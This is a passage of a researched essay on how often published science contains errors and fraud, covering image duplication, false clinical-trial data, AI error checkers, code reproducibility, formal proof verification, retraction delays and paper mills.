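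The measured error rate depends as much on what counts as an error as on which journals are checked. An earlier study by Oksvold reported duplicated images in 24.2% of 120 papers from three cancer journals, while Bik and her colleagues found them in 6.8% of 427 papers from the same journals. Many of Oksvold's cases reused an image to show the same experiment again, which Bik's group doesn't consider an error. Some fields may also be much worse than others. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports problems in 40% of the animal studies of bleeding around the brain that it examined.

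### Clinical trials with false data

Invented numbers are harder to spot than duplicated photographs, because a trial report condenses thousands of measurements into a few averages. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020), an editor at *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he obtained spreadsheets with each patient's data. He looked for impossible values, repeated sequences and copied rows, and called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its problems were bad enough that a journal would have retracted it.

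| | Trials | False data | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

An editor who saw only the manuscripts would have concluded that false data was rare. Carlisle himself edited one of the zombie trials through five revisions before the journal published it. He noticed the copied segments only when he got the spreadsheet and sorted its 536 rows by age, height and weight.

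The 153 trials were not a random sample. At first, the journal asked for patient data only when something looked suspicious, but this barely affected the results because only 16 of the spreadsheets came from that period. Of the other 137 trials, 59 (43%) had false data and 35 (26%) were zombies, almost the same as the overall rates. From 2019, the journal routinely asked for data from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts, which is a bigger problem because trials from elsewhere may be better or worse. If Carlisle's judgements were right, at least 14% of all submissions had false data.

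He acknowledges that those judgements are open to question. He worked alone, knew who the authors were, and was more likely to distrust people who had submitted a zombie before. He also counted incorrect calculations as false data, so the 44% includes some honest mistakes. The share of zombies is the better estimate for levels 3 and 4. Both rates are for submissions rather than published papers, though authors later published 24 of the trials with false data, mostly in other journals.

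Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the same submissions and counted 35 (17%) that would have warranted retraction. They relied on the journal's original investigations, so their count is not independent confirmation. They also looked for features of the manuscripts that could have identified the 35, but found none that were reliable. Patient data was available for all 35. On a standard checklist for bias in trials, the 35 were rated high-risk slightly less often than trials with milder problems.

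However, *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs* examined how patients' characteristics were distributed at the start of spinal trials and found no sign that researchers were widely failing to assign people at random. This is only partly reassuring, because when Carlisle ran a related test on the averages reported in the trials he examined, it missed 86% of the zombies at the threshold he used.

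### Errors that language models find

Software like statcheck finds only the kinds of error its programmers anticipated. Language models can look for almost any kind, including mistakes in proofs, but they also report errors that aren't there.

The most useful survey so far, *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-5 to check 2,500 machine learning papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables. A second pass removed suspected false alarms and marked mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change results, alter their interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper. It marked at least one mistake as potentially substantive in about 27% of the papers.

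The researchers then checked all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive. They had picked only papers with at least one potentially substantive flag, so these shares may not hold for the rest. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Combining the two rates gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes a paper really contains:

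4.7 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60 = 6.5 mistakes per paper

This could be wrong in either direction, since planted errors are an imperfect guide to real ones.

Bianchi and colleagues also found that the average number of mistakes rose from 3.8 per NeurIPS paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and from 4.1 per ICLR paper in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025. Longer appendices can't fully explain this, since the number also rose in the first ten pages of NeurIPS papers. But authors may be fitting more mathematics into each page, which would produce more mistakes even if they were as careful as before. Similarly, the number of tests per psychology article rose between 1985 and 2013, while the share of inconsistent p-values stayed level or fell.

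Without human checks, the number of errors that language models report can depend more on the model than on the papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". One model reported them in almost every article. A manual check found that some claims of error were wrong, some were correct but minor, and some were plausible.

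A widely shared analysis in November 2026 used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, objects that many of them are the AI's own errors. He asked an astrophysicist, Paul Torrey, to look at several. Torrey thought that the paper at the top of the list was perhaps generous about how well its simulations matched observations, but that its evidence supported the claim. The analysis indexed about 150,000 papers, but the 872 came from detailed checks of only 659, including the 200 most cited, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for astrophysics.

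In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Castillo-Ramirez describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and experts confirmed all of them. The sample is small, and it is selective because one of the five was his own paper, which he already suspected contained a mistake.

Error counts will probably rise as models improve, even if the papers don't change. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) collected 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions, and no model it tested found more than about a fifth of them. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro found over half of the equation and proof errors in the collection's mathematics and computer science papers.

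The increase in invented references is harder to attribute to better detection, because Maxim Topaz and colleagues applied the same method to every year. They found that about 1 in 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023 had at least one invented reference, compared with 1 in 458 from 2025 and 1 in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Their system was right about 91% of the time, as CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports. Many of these cases belong near the bottom of the scale, because most affected papers had only one or two invented references, and Topaz thinks many of these were honest mistakes.

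### Why retractions undercount errors

Retractions are far rarer than any of these errors. In May 2016, PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, listed 4,160 retracted publications among more than 24 million articles, or about 0.017%, according to Bik and her colleagues.

| Level | What researchers counted | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Any mistake flagged by GPT-5 in machine learning (Bianchi and colleagues) | 99.2% |
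| 2 | An inconsistent p-value in psychology (Nuijten and colleagues) | 49.6% |
| 2–3 | A potentially substantive mistake flagged by GPT-5 (Bianchi and colleagues) | 27% |
| 2–3 | A gross inconsistency in psychology (Nuijten and colleagues) | 12.9% |
| 1–4 | A duplicated image in biology (Bik and colleagues) | 3.8% |
| 3–4 | A zombie trial among submissions to *Anaesthesia* (Carlisle) | 8%, or 26% with patient data |
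| Mostly 4 | A retraction in PubMed, 2016 (Bik and colleagues) | 0.017% |

The PubMed figure is ten years old and includes many kinds of article, so the comparison is rough. But even if the retraction rate were ten times higher today, it would still be far below the other rates.

Part of the gap is appropriate, since nobody should retract a paper over a mislabelled table. But a paper with a fatal flaw also has to pass through two more steps before it becomes a retraction. Someone has to notice the flaw, and the journal has to act. Suppose 2% of papers have a fatal flaw, readers notice 5% of those flaws, and journals retract a fifth of the papers involved:

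0.02 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

These numbers are invented, but they show that there can be a serious problem even when the retraction rate is tiny. A rise in retractions is equally hard to interpret, because it could mean that more papers are flawed, more people are looking for flaws, or journals are more willing to act.

Retractions are an especially poor measure of honest error, because most result from misconduct. On arXiv, where authors can withdraw their own papers, the most common reason for withdrawal is a critical error. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) counts 6,018 withdrawals for this reason by September 2024. Authors probably find it easier to admit a mistake there than to ask a journal for a retraction. According to Castillo-Ramirez, mathematicians rarely correct published mistakes in public, and specialists pass on the corrections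 informally.

### How many errors change the conclusions

Some evidence suggests that most errors are harmless. In the psychology data, authors reported 76.6% of their p-values as significant, and 74.4% were significant after statcheck recalculated them, so thousands of gross inconsistencies changed the overall share by only 2.2 percentage points. Most of the mistakes in machine learning papers were also minor and didn't alter the main conclusions. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI will soon be able to audit all published research* (2025) predicts that a full audit of science would find some fraud and a much larger amount of routine work with ordinary errors.

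However, statcheck can't detect a badly designed study or an analysis the authors chose because it gave the answer they wanted, since the numbers in both can be consistent. Gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values that authors reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%). Authors may round in their own favour or double-check only the results they dislike. Journals may also be more likely to publish papers whose mistakes make a result look significant.

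The strongest evidence that errors matter comes from medicine. Alfirevic and colleagues screened 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews, which combine trials to guide treatment, and judged 95 of the trials too untrustworthy to include. Removing those trials changed 14 of the reviews, six in important ways, according to *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*. But failing a screening test doesn't prove that a trial's data is false. Removing a quarter of the trials at random would also change some reviews, if only by making their results less certain, so the effect of removing the untrustworthy trials should be compared with the effect of random removal.

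Estimates for medicine as a whole are much weaker. In an editorial on Carlisle's paper, Ioannidis (2020) suggested that there could be hundreds of thousands of problematic trials across all disciplines. He was extrapolating from submissions to one journal, and the patient data came mostly from a few countries. Ioannidis later wrote, in *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science*, that Carlisle had found that 30–40% of the trials he requested data for were zombies, but the actual figure was 26%.

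Both sides could be right, because a small share of bad papers can badly distort the results when other researchers combine studies. Suppose four honest trials with 100 patients each find that a drug has no effect, and one fabricated trial with 400 patients reports a ten-point improvement. Only one paper in five is false, but an average weighted by patient numbers would wrongly show a five-point benefit.

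## What referees leave unchecked: code, data and computations

Most reviewers never see a paper's data, so they miss most errors that can't be detected from the paper alone. Carlisle, for example, could spot the copied patient records in a clinical trial only once he had the spreadsheet.

### What a few hours of reviewing covers

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2015), in *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial*, collected the instructions that medical journals and the research literature give to trial reviewers and condensed them into 36 tasks. The tasks include judging the risk of bias, the choice of control group and the statistical methods, and asking whether the conclusions follow from the results. None involves opening the data or rerunning the analysis, and the only calculation that reviewers are specifically supposed to check is the sample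 size.

Chauvin and colleagues also asked 203 people who had reviewed trials to rank the tasks. About 81% usually spent four hours or less reviewing a trial. The reviewers ranked reading the appendices 34th, ahead of only the paper's language and the format of its references.

| What reviewers usually leave out | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Looking for errors or invented values in the raw data | The authors don't supply the data |
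| Running the code | It takes too long, even when the authors supply the code |
| Checking a complicated statistical analysis | The reviewers aren't statisticians |
| Repeating an experiment or a very large computation | The reviewers don't have the equipment or access |
| Comparing a trial with its public registration | Nobody tells them to |

The most basic obstacle to checking an analysis is not having the data and code. Journals rarely require them, so even a specialist statistical reviewer can't vouch that the authors programmed the analysis correctly, as *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts* points out. Asking for the files later often fails. *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* reports that when researchers asked 118 authors for the data and code behind their published reviews, only 22 sent any data.

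Editors can press for data because they can refuse to publish. *CODECHECK* (Nüst and Eglen, 2021) cites the case of Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, the editor of *Molecular Brain*, who asked for the raw data behind 41 submissions before sending them to reviewers. Authors withdrew 21 of them, and Miyakawa rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data they sent was insufficient. He suspected that some of the data had never existed, though some authors may have withdrawn because it was easier to try another journal. The 41 submissions probably weren't typical, since he had asked for data from fewer than a quarter of those he handled.

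Even when authors supply code and data, reviewers may not use them. *Reproducibility and replicability in research* (Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2025) surveyed 452 professors in the United States and India. One engineer said that many top machine learning conferences now encourage authors to submit code, but that he wasn't willing to run it as a reviewer because of time pressure.

Reviewers may also lack the skill to check a paper's statistics. According to *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts*, 34% of the 107 journals that answered a survey rarely or never used specialist statistical reviewers, and 23% used them for every article. Some checks need equipment or permission, too. A reviewer can't repeat a two-year mouse experiment and may not be allowed to open confidential tax records.

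Some omissions would be easy to fix. Researchers publicly register what they plan to measure in a clinical trial before it begins, so comparing the paper with the registration can show whether they later switched to a more flattering result. None of the editors whose instructions Chauvin and colleagues examined clearly asked for this comparison. Only 5% clearly asked reviewers to evaluate the risk of bias, which the reviewers considered their most important task. Reviewers in other fields also follow the venue's requirements. Most of those interviewed for *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US* hadn't asked authors for data or code, because the conferences didn't require it.

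### What happens when someone runs the code

A result is computationally reproducible if running the authors' code on their data gives the published numbers. This is a minimal standard, since a wrong analysis can give the same wrong answer every time, but a lot of published code doesn't meet it.

Trisovic, Lau and Pasquier (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, downloaded more than 9,000 files written in R, a statistical programming language. The files came from over 2,000 datasets that researchers had posted on the Harvard Dataverse between 2010 and 2020 so that others could reproduce their work. When run in a clean computing environment, 74% of the files stopped with an error. Automatically fixing common problems reduced this to 56%.

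For Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, running without an error was only the first test. A Jupyter notebook is a document that stores code together with its output, so they could rerun each notebook and compare the new output with the old. They automated the whole process:

| Stage | Notebooks left |
|---|---|
| Notebooks linked to biomedical papers | 27,271 |
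| Written in Python, with a standard list of the software they need | 15,817 |
| All the listed software installed successfully | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as before | 879 |

The success rate was 8% for the notebooks that were run and 3% for all those found. The remaining results were not necessarily wrong. Most of the failures were crashes, and a notebook can crash because it looks for a file in a folder that exists only on the author's laptop. The 324 notebooks that ran but gave different results are more worrying, though some of these differences may also be harmless, for example if the code uses random numbers.

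These studies also cover only papers that came with some data or code. *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers* looked at ecology papers published between 2018 and 2022, whether or not they came with either. Only 28% had enough shared data and code to attempt a reproduction, and the code ran for 7% of all the papers.

Results are far better in economics and political science, where leading journals require authors to share their materials and people usually repair small faults before giving up. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, 2026), independent teams reproduced 85% of 110 articles published in 12 such journals in 2022 and 2023. The teams fixed wrong file paths and installed missing software without counting either as a failure, while an automated study would have failed many of the same articles.

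The 85% is probably an upper bound for these two fields. The teams mostly chose their own papers from shortlists, papers with public data were over-represented, and most of the journals already employed someone to check the materials. Only about 30% of the articles came with the raw data and the code that cleaned it. For the rest, the teams started from data that the authors had already processed, so they couldn't have found a mistake in the processing.

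Missing files seem to cause most of the remaining failures. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI-assisted system that tried to reproduce 384 papers published in the top three political science journals between 2010 and 2025. It fully reproduced 29.6% of the papers from before the journals adopted a data-access policy and 79.8% of those from after. The system obtained the materials for 251 papers and fully reproduced 237 of them (94.4%). The other 133 had no accessible package and account for about nine in ten failures. Journals that want reproducible papers should therefore start by requiring access to the code and data.

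Brodeur's teams also tested whether results were robust by making different but reasonable choices with the same data, such as dropping outliers or adding a control variable. Of the estimates that were statistically significant in the original papers, 72% stayed significant and in the same direction. More experienced teams found less robustness, so the figure might have been lower if every team had been experienced. The teams worked on each paper for an average of 13 days, though not necessarily full days, so a reviewer with four hours could not do the same checks.

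### A journal that reruns the analysis

The American Economic Association (AEA) has checked the code and data for its journals since 2019. Its data editor, Lars Vilhuber, runs a lab at Cornell University where undergraduates do most of the checking. Vilhuber, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification*, describe how a paper moves through the lab:

1. A journal editor accepts the paper conditionally. The authors then deposit a package containing their code, the data they can share, and a README file that explains where all the data came from and how to run the programs. Under the AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, they must include the programs that processed the raw data even if they can't share the data itself.
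2. The lab gives the package to the next available student, who looks for missing programs and poorly documented data.
3. Senior members of the lab decide whether it has the software, computing power and access to data that the case needs. They may pass a difficult case to a more experienced student or an outside partner.
4. The student runs the programs, following the authors' instructions as closely as possible, and tries to reproduce the paper's results.
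5. The student writes a report. A more experienced student reviews it, then the data editor does, and the authors receive it.
6. The authors fix the problems and resubmit the package. If a key table or figure didn't reproduce, the lab runs the new version, with the same student if possible. The paper gets its final acceptance once the data editor approves the package.

About 50 students worked in the lab each year, with 15 to 20 active in any given week. During term they could work up to 10 hours a week, starting at $13.45 an hour. In one year the lab handled 415 manuscripts. If 15 to 20 students worked 10 hours a week for 50 weeks, each manuscript would take 18 to 24 hours, or roughly $240 to $325 in student wages. This rough estimate leaves out the data editor, his assistant and the graduate students, but it suggests that rerunning an economics paper takes about as much time as three or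 four six-hour reviews.

A case typically spends 10 to 14 days with a student, and the median time to full acceptance is four to six weeks, though some cases take longer. The economist Arthur Seibold submitted his package in August 2020, got a request for revisions in October and had his paper accepted in December. Preparing the package took him a week at the German State Pension Fund, where the confidential data was kept, and he found a small error in his own results while doing it. The AEA couldn't rerun his analysis because the data was confidential, so it only inspected the package by hand.

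The lab has now handled about 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, according to the AEA Data Editor. Each of its 201 undergraduates needed about 20 hours of training. The checks take none of the reviewers' time, and the lab doesn't check papers that the journals reject. But reviewers give their verdict before anyone knows whether the code works. The model also depends on a wealthy association willing to pay, and the Data Editor expects the AEA to cut his budget.

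CODECHECK, started by Stephen Eglen and Daniel Nüst, uses volunteers for a similar but less demanding check. A volunteer runs the authors' code and contacts them if it fails. If the code works, the volunteer publishes a certificate that reviewers and readers can consult. In one version of the scheme, described in ZBW's *Codecheck*, researchers who check someone else's code get their own checked in return.

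The AEA's check covers more than CODECHECK does. Eglen and Nüst (2026), in *CODECHECK*, explain that a volunteer confirms that the code produces the expected number of output files, but doesn't check their contents or whether the code is valid. They call the threshold deliberately low and admit that the system would be easy to cheat. Eglen has never failed to reproduce a paper this way, which isn't surprising when authors choose to take part and can keep fixing their code until it runs. The AEA's check is compulsory and covers the numbers in the paper, but Vilhuber and colleagues accept that it can't show that the analysis was right either.

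### A missing zero

Referees can find some errors without data or code. In October 2024 the journal *Chemosphere* published *From e-waste to living space*, in which Liu, Brandsma and Schreder tested black plastic household products for flame retardants. These chemicals can get into new products when manufacturers recycle the plastic from old electronics. The paper estimated that a person using contaminated kitchen utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one flame retardant, BDE-209, and compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day.

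For a 60-kilogram adult, the limit is:

60 × 7,000 = 420,000 nanograms a day

The paper gave the limit as 42,000, so the estimated intake looked like 83% of the limit when it was about 8%. News outlets had already told people to throw away their black spatulas by the time Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University, pointed out the mistake.

The authors corrected the figure in December 2024 and maintained that the error didn't affect the paper's overall conclusion. They had a point, since the error didn't change their measurements of the products, and their main argument was that recycling spreads flame retardants into things that shouldn't contain them. But many readers wanted to know whether their spatula was dangerous, and the corrected figure was much less alarming.

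Every number in this calculation was in the paper, so a reviewer could have checked it in seconds. Programs like statcheck wouldn't have detected the error, because they check statistical tests. Reviewers may skip sums like this because they look too simple to be wrong, and a paper can contain dozens of them.

### Proofs too long to referee

Mathematicians put the whole argument in the paper, so in principle a reviewer can check everything. In 1998 Thomas Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space. The proof had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data.

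The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of 12 referees. After about four years, the panel reported that it was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it, because the referees couldn't check all of the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal still published the mathematical part in 2005.

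Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so he started a project to write a formal proof. In a formal proof, people write out every definition and step in a language that a computer can read, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by the rules of logic. Nobody has to rely on the author or a referee to check the steps. Hales and 21 colleagues finished in 2014, after 11 years, and published the result in 2017 as *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*.

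AI has made checking proofs by computer far quicker. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and many mathematicians contributed to its proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. They announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one part relied on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, which took more than 1,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 24 days, directed by the company's staff. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

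The following month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. At ten seconds per line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read it. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A 76,000-line version followed within a week. It would take about five weeks to read at the same speed, so it is much more useful to anyone who wants to understand the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude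 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

People still have to check that the formal statement means what its authors claim. The computer confirms that the proof establishes the statement as written, but it can't tell whether someone wrote down the wrong statement. For the Kepler conjecture, Hales and his colleagues described a packing by the centres of its balls. Each ball has radius 1, so any two centres must be at least 2 apart. The theorem then states that the number of centres within a distance *r* of a fixed point is at most

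π*r*³/√18 + *c r*²

The first term is about 0.74*r*³, which is where the 74% comes from, and the second allows for balls near the edge.

Suppose someone had typed "at least 3 apart" by mistake. A simple comparison of volumes would then limit the number of centres to about 0.30*r*³, plus a similar allowance for the edge. The theorem would take only a few lines to prove, and the computer would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would not settle Kepler's problem. A reader also has to check that the proof doesn't assume anything extra, which is easy in Lean because it can list every axiom that a theorem depends on.

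How much people still have to check depends on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis takes one sentence to state once the zeta function is defined, and Lean's shared library contains a formal version of it, although no one has proved it. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because it includes the list of groups, which has 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, the largest with about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. A definition that was too loose would let in groups that don't belong on the list, and the theorem would be weaker than it seems, so people who know these groups have to check each definition.

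## Finding and correcting errors after publication

Once a journal publishes a paper, anyone can check it, including people with expertise that no editor would think to seek. The *American Economic Review* retracted a 2019 paper on a work programme in post-war Italy after a font expert noticed modern lettering in images supposedly produced in the mid-twentieth century, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal's investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026). Few reviewers could have spotted this, and rerunning the analysis wouldn't have revealed it.

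### From a complaint to a retraction

A reader who finds a problem can write to the journal or post a comment on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers. PubPeer accepts comments on any publication with a standard identifier, such as a DOI, and people can post anonymously. The site emails the authors, who can reply and upload their original data and images (Indiana University, 2022).

If the editor takes up the complaint, the case usually goes like this:

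1. The editor asks the authors for an explanation, and often for the raw data or original images.
2. If the editor suspects misconduct, they contact the authors' university, which may start its own investigation.
3. The editor closes the case or publishes a notice. A correction fixes an error that leaves the main findings standing. An expression of concern warns readers about a problem that the journal hasn't resolved yet. A retraction tells them not to rely on the paper at all.

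Correcting an error after it has been found can take years. Many publishers wait for a university to request a retraction, according to Scientific American's *Science Corrects Itself, Right?*, and universities have little reason to hurry. *Corrections and Retractions*, from the US National Academies, recommends keeping the university's inquiry separate from the editor's. The university has to find out who did what and whether they meant to, but the editor only has to decide whether the paper is reliable. If the same photograph represents two different experiments, for example, the editor doesn't need to know who copied it to make that decision.

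Journals can be slow to retract a paper even when its author asks them to. In November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) reported that Elsevier was still investigating a paper a year after plagiarism allegations and a retraction request from the author.

### How long it takes and how often journals act

Retractions typically come about 2.4 years after publication, according to Wen Lele's *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (2026), a Chinese news story about the National Academies' report. Journals rarely disclose when they first heard about a problem, so it's hard to say how much of that time they spend handling the complaint.

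Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, measured how long corrections and retractions took after a comment on PubPeer. Corrections took 296 days and retractions 541 days, or about 18 months. The full delay is probably longer, since these figures leave out cases that were still waiting. Editors may not have seen the comments straight away, so they weren't necessarily working on a case for all of that time.

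Ortega and Delgado-Quirós also measured how often journals acted. They found 14,290 papers whose PubPeer comments reported errors or misconduct, and journals had published notices for 21.5% of them:

| What the comments reported | Papers | Share with a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated data or images | 10,989 | 20.5% |
| Plagiarism, fake peer review and other publishing fraud | 1,698 | 29.4% |
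| Methodological flaws | 1,195 | 19.2% |
| Honest errors | 408 | 21.1% |

The true share is probably higher, because the comments were collected by January 2020 and many notices would have come later. Extrapolating from older papers gives an estimate of 34% for papers published in 2019. The share also varied a lot by journal. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* had acted on 38% of its problem papers and *Oncotarget* on 13%.

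Not every critical comment deserves a notice, and people disagree about which ones do. In a small earlier study, Wager and Veitch judged that nine papers needed action from the journal. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós went through the same classification and counted 31, mostly because they included methodological problems. Journals had published five notices, so the response rate was 56% by the first count and 16% by the second. According to an abstract on the Peer Review Congress website, the editors had issued those notices without knowing about the PubPeer comments.

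The National Academies want editors to finish most reviews of a single paper within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months. Wen points out that existing guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics ask only for a "timely" response. The National Academies also recommend that journals look for complaints online instead of waiting for them to arrive.

The National Academies delayed a report by five days because some of its references gave authors' first names incorrectly. According to their *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), staff had added references in response to peer review and nobody did a final check afterwards.

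### Who finds the errors

A few people do much of this work, mostly unpaid. In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026), the psychologist Dorothy Bishop examined 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. She expected 10–20% to have received critical PubPeer comments before retraction or withdrawal, but 58% had. The ten most prolific commenters were the first to comment on 27% of the 800 papers, nearly half of those with earlier comments.

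A comment that came before a retraction didn't necessarily cause it, since the journal may have heard about the problem from someone else. The ten commenters' share could also be higher than 27%, because many people post under changing pseudonyms. Either way, if a few of these commenters stopped posting, journals would probably retract noticeably fewer highly cited papers.

Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who led the survey of duplicated images in biology papers, is the best known of these investigators. She left her job in 2019 to look for image problems full-time.

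The behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons look for problems in data and write about them on their blog, Data Colada. In 2023 they questioned four papers co-authored by Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor who studied dishonesty. For one paper, they examined a hidden record in the Excel data file of the order in which Excel calculates its formulas. The record suggested that someone had moved rows from one experimental group to another, and those rows strongly favoured the paper's result. Gino denies committing fraud.

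Retraction Watch, which the journalists Ivan Oransky and Adam Marcus started in 2010, reports on individual cases and maintains a database of retractions. The database listed more than 63,000 retracted articles by February 2026, according to TUHH (2026), a technical university in Hamburg. Researchers can use the database to study retractions in bulk, and the 2.4-year figure comes from it. Retraction Watch announced in December that the nonprofit behind it had won the institutional prize in this year's Einstein Foundation Award for research quality.

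### Paper mills and mass retractions

Many retractions now involve paper mills rather than mistakes by individual researchers. Paper mills are businesses that mass-produce fabricated or very poor papers and sell them to people who need publications. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record. More than 8,000 of these came from Hindawi, a publisher that Wiley had bought two years earlier. Many had appeared in special issues, where guest editors controlled the peer review.

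In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 32,786 papers that experts suspected of coming from paper mills. They matched 29,956 of these to a large index of publications, and journals had retracted only 8,589 (28.7%) of the matched papers.

They also compared how fast different kinds of papers were growing. The number of suspected paper-mill papers doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of retracted papers doubled every 3.3 years and the total number of papers every 15 years. If the first two trends continued, the number of suspected fakes for each retracted paper would double in:

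1 ÷ (1/1.5 − 1/3.3) = 2.75 years

This may exaggerate the growth of fraud because, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge, people may have got better at detecting it or started looking harder. On the other hand, experts think the vast majority of paper-mill papers remain undetected.

Some fraud also has help from journal editors. Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors at PLOS ONE with suspicious patterns, such as accepting an unusual number of papers that were later retracted. They made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its papers, but 30.2% of its retracted papers. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted. Adding reviewers wouldn't help much when the editor who chooses them is involved in the fraud.

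Paper mills and the brokers who place their papers also adapt. One company, ARDA, advertised guaranteed publication in 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. One journal on its list was about HIV/AIDS care but published an article about roasting hazelnuts. Databases such as Scopus sometimes stop listing journals with poor practices, which makes those journals less useful to ARDA's customers. When Scopus dropped a group of the journals on ARDA's list, the company replaced them with others.

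### Why fake papers are easier to find in batches

A paper mill saves money by reusing material, which links its papers. Richardson and colleagues used PubPeer reports to map 2,213 papers that shared images, and found that they formed only 20 separate networks, the largest with 622 papers. Papers that shared images also tended to come from the same publishers at about the same time, as you would expect if a mill had produced them together.

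Suppose a mill publishes 50 papers using the same set of images, and each has a 5% chance that a reader will notice something wrong. If those chances are independent, the chance that someone notices at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

Once someone notices reused images in one of 50 papers that share them, an investigator can search for those images and find the other 49. But a subtle mistake in one equation still has only a 5% chance of being noticed, because nothing links the paper to others with mistakes. Finding 50 such errors takes 50 separate readers, each of whom has to understand the paper.

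A paper-mill product might look normal until someone compares it with several others, which reviewers can't easily do because each of them sees one submission at a time. Publishers can compare thousands of submissions, so they are much better placed to catch paper mills, and their checks don't take any of the reviewers' time.

Journals don't always act after someone finds a batch of suspect papers. They had retracted only 34.1% of the papers in the networks linked by shared images, even though the shared images imply that the studies didn't happen as described. Science's *Retractions lag for wave of suspect papers* (2024) describes journals that were still slow to respond years after whistleblowers questioned nearly 300 papers.

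When journals do act, they often retract many papers at once. *Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal, retracted 119 papers in October during an investigation into suspected paper mills, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns* (2026) reports that *Ceramics International* had retracted 56 papers by August this year, mostly at the request of an independent expert.

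Oransky and Jennifer Byrne, one of the researchers on the fraud study, told The Scientist (2026) that rising retractions are a good sign, because they mean journals are cleaning up the literature. This seems right for paper mills, as long as the number of fake papers isn't rising even faster. It's much less clear that it's right for ordinary errors. Most retractions in 2023 came in batches of more than ten, so the total could rise a lot without journals getting any better at correcting single mistakes.

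### Paying people to look

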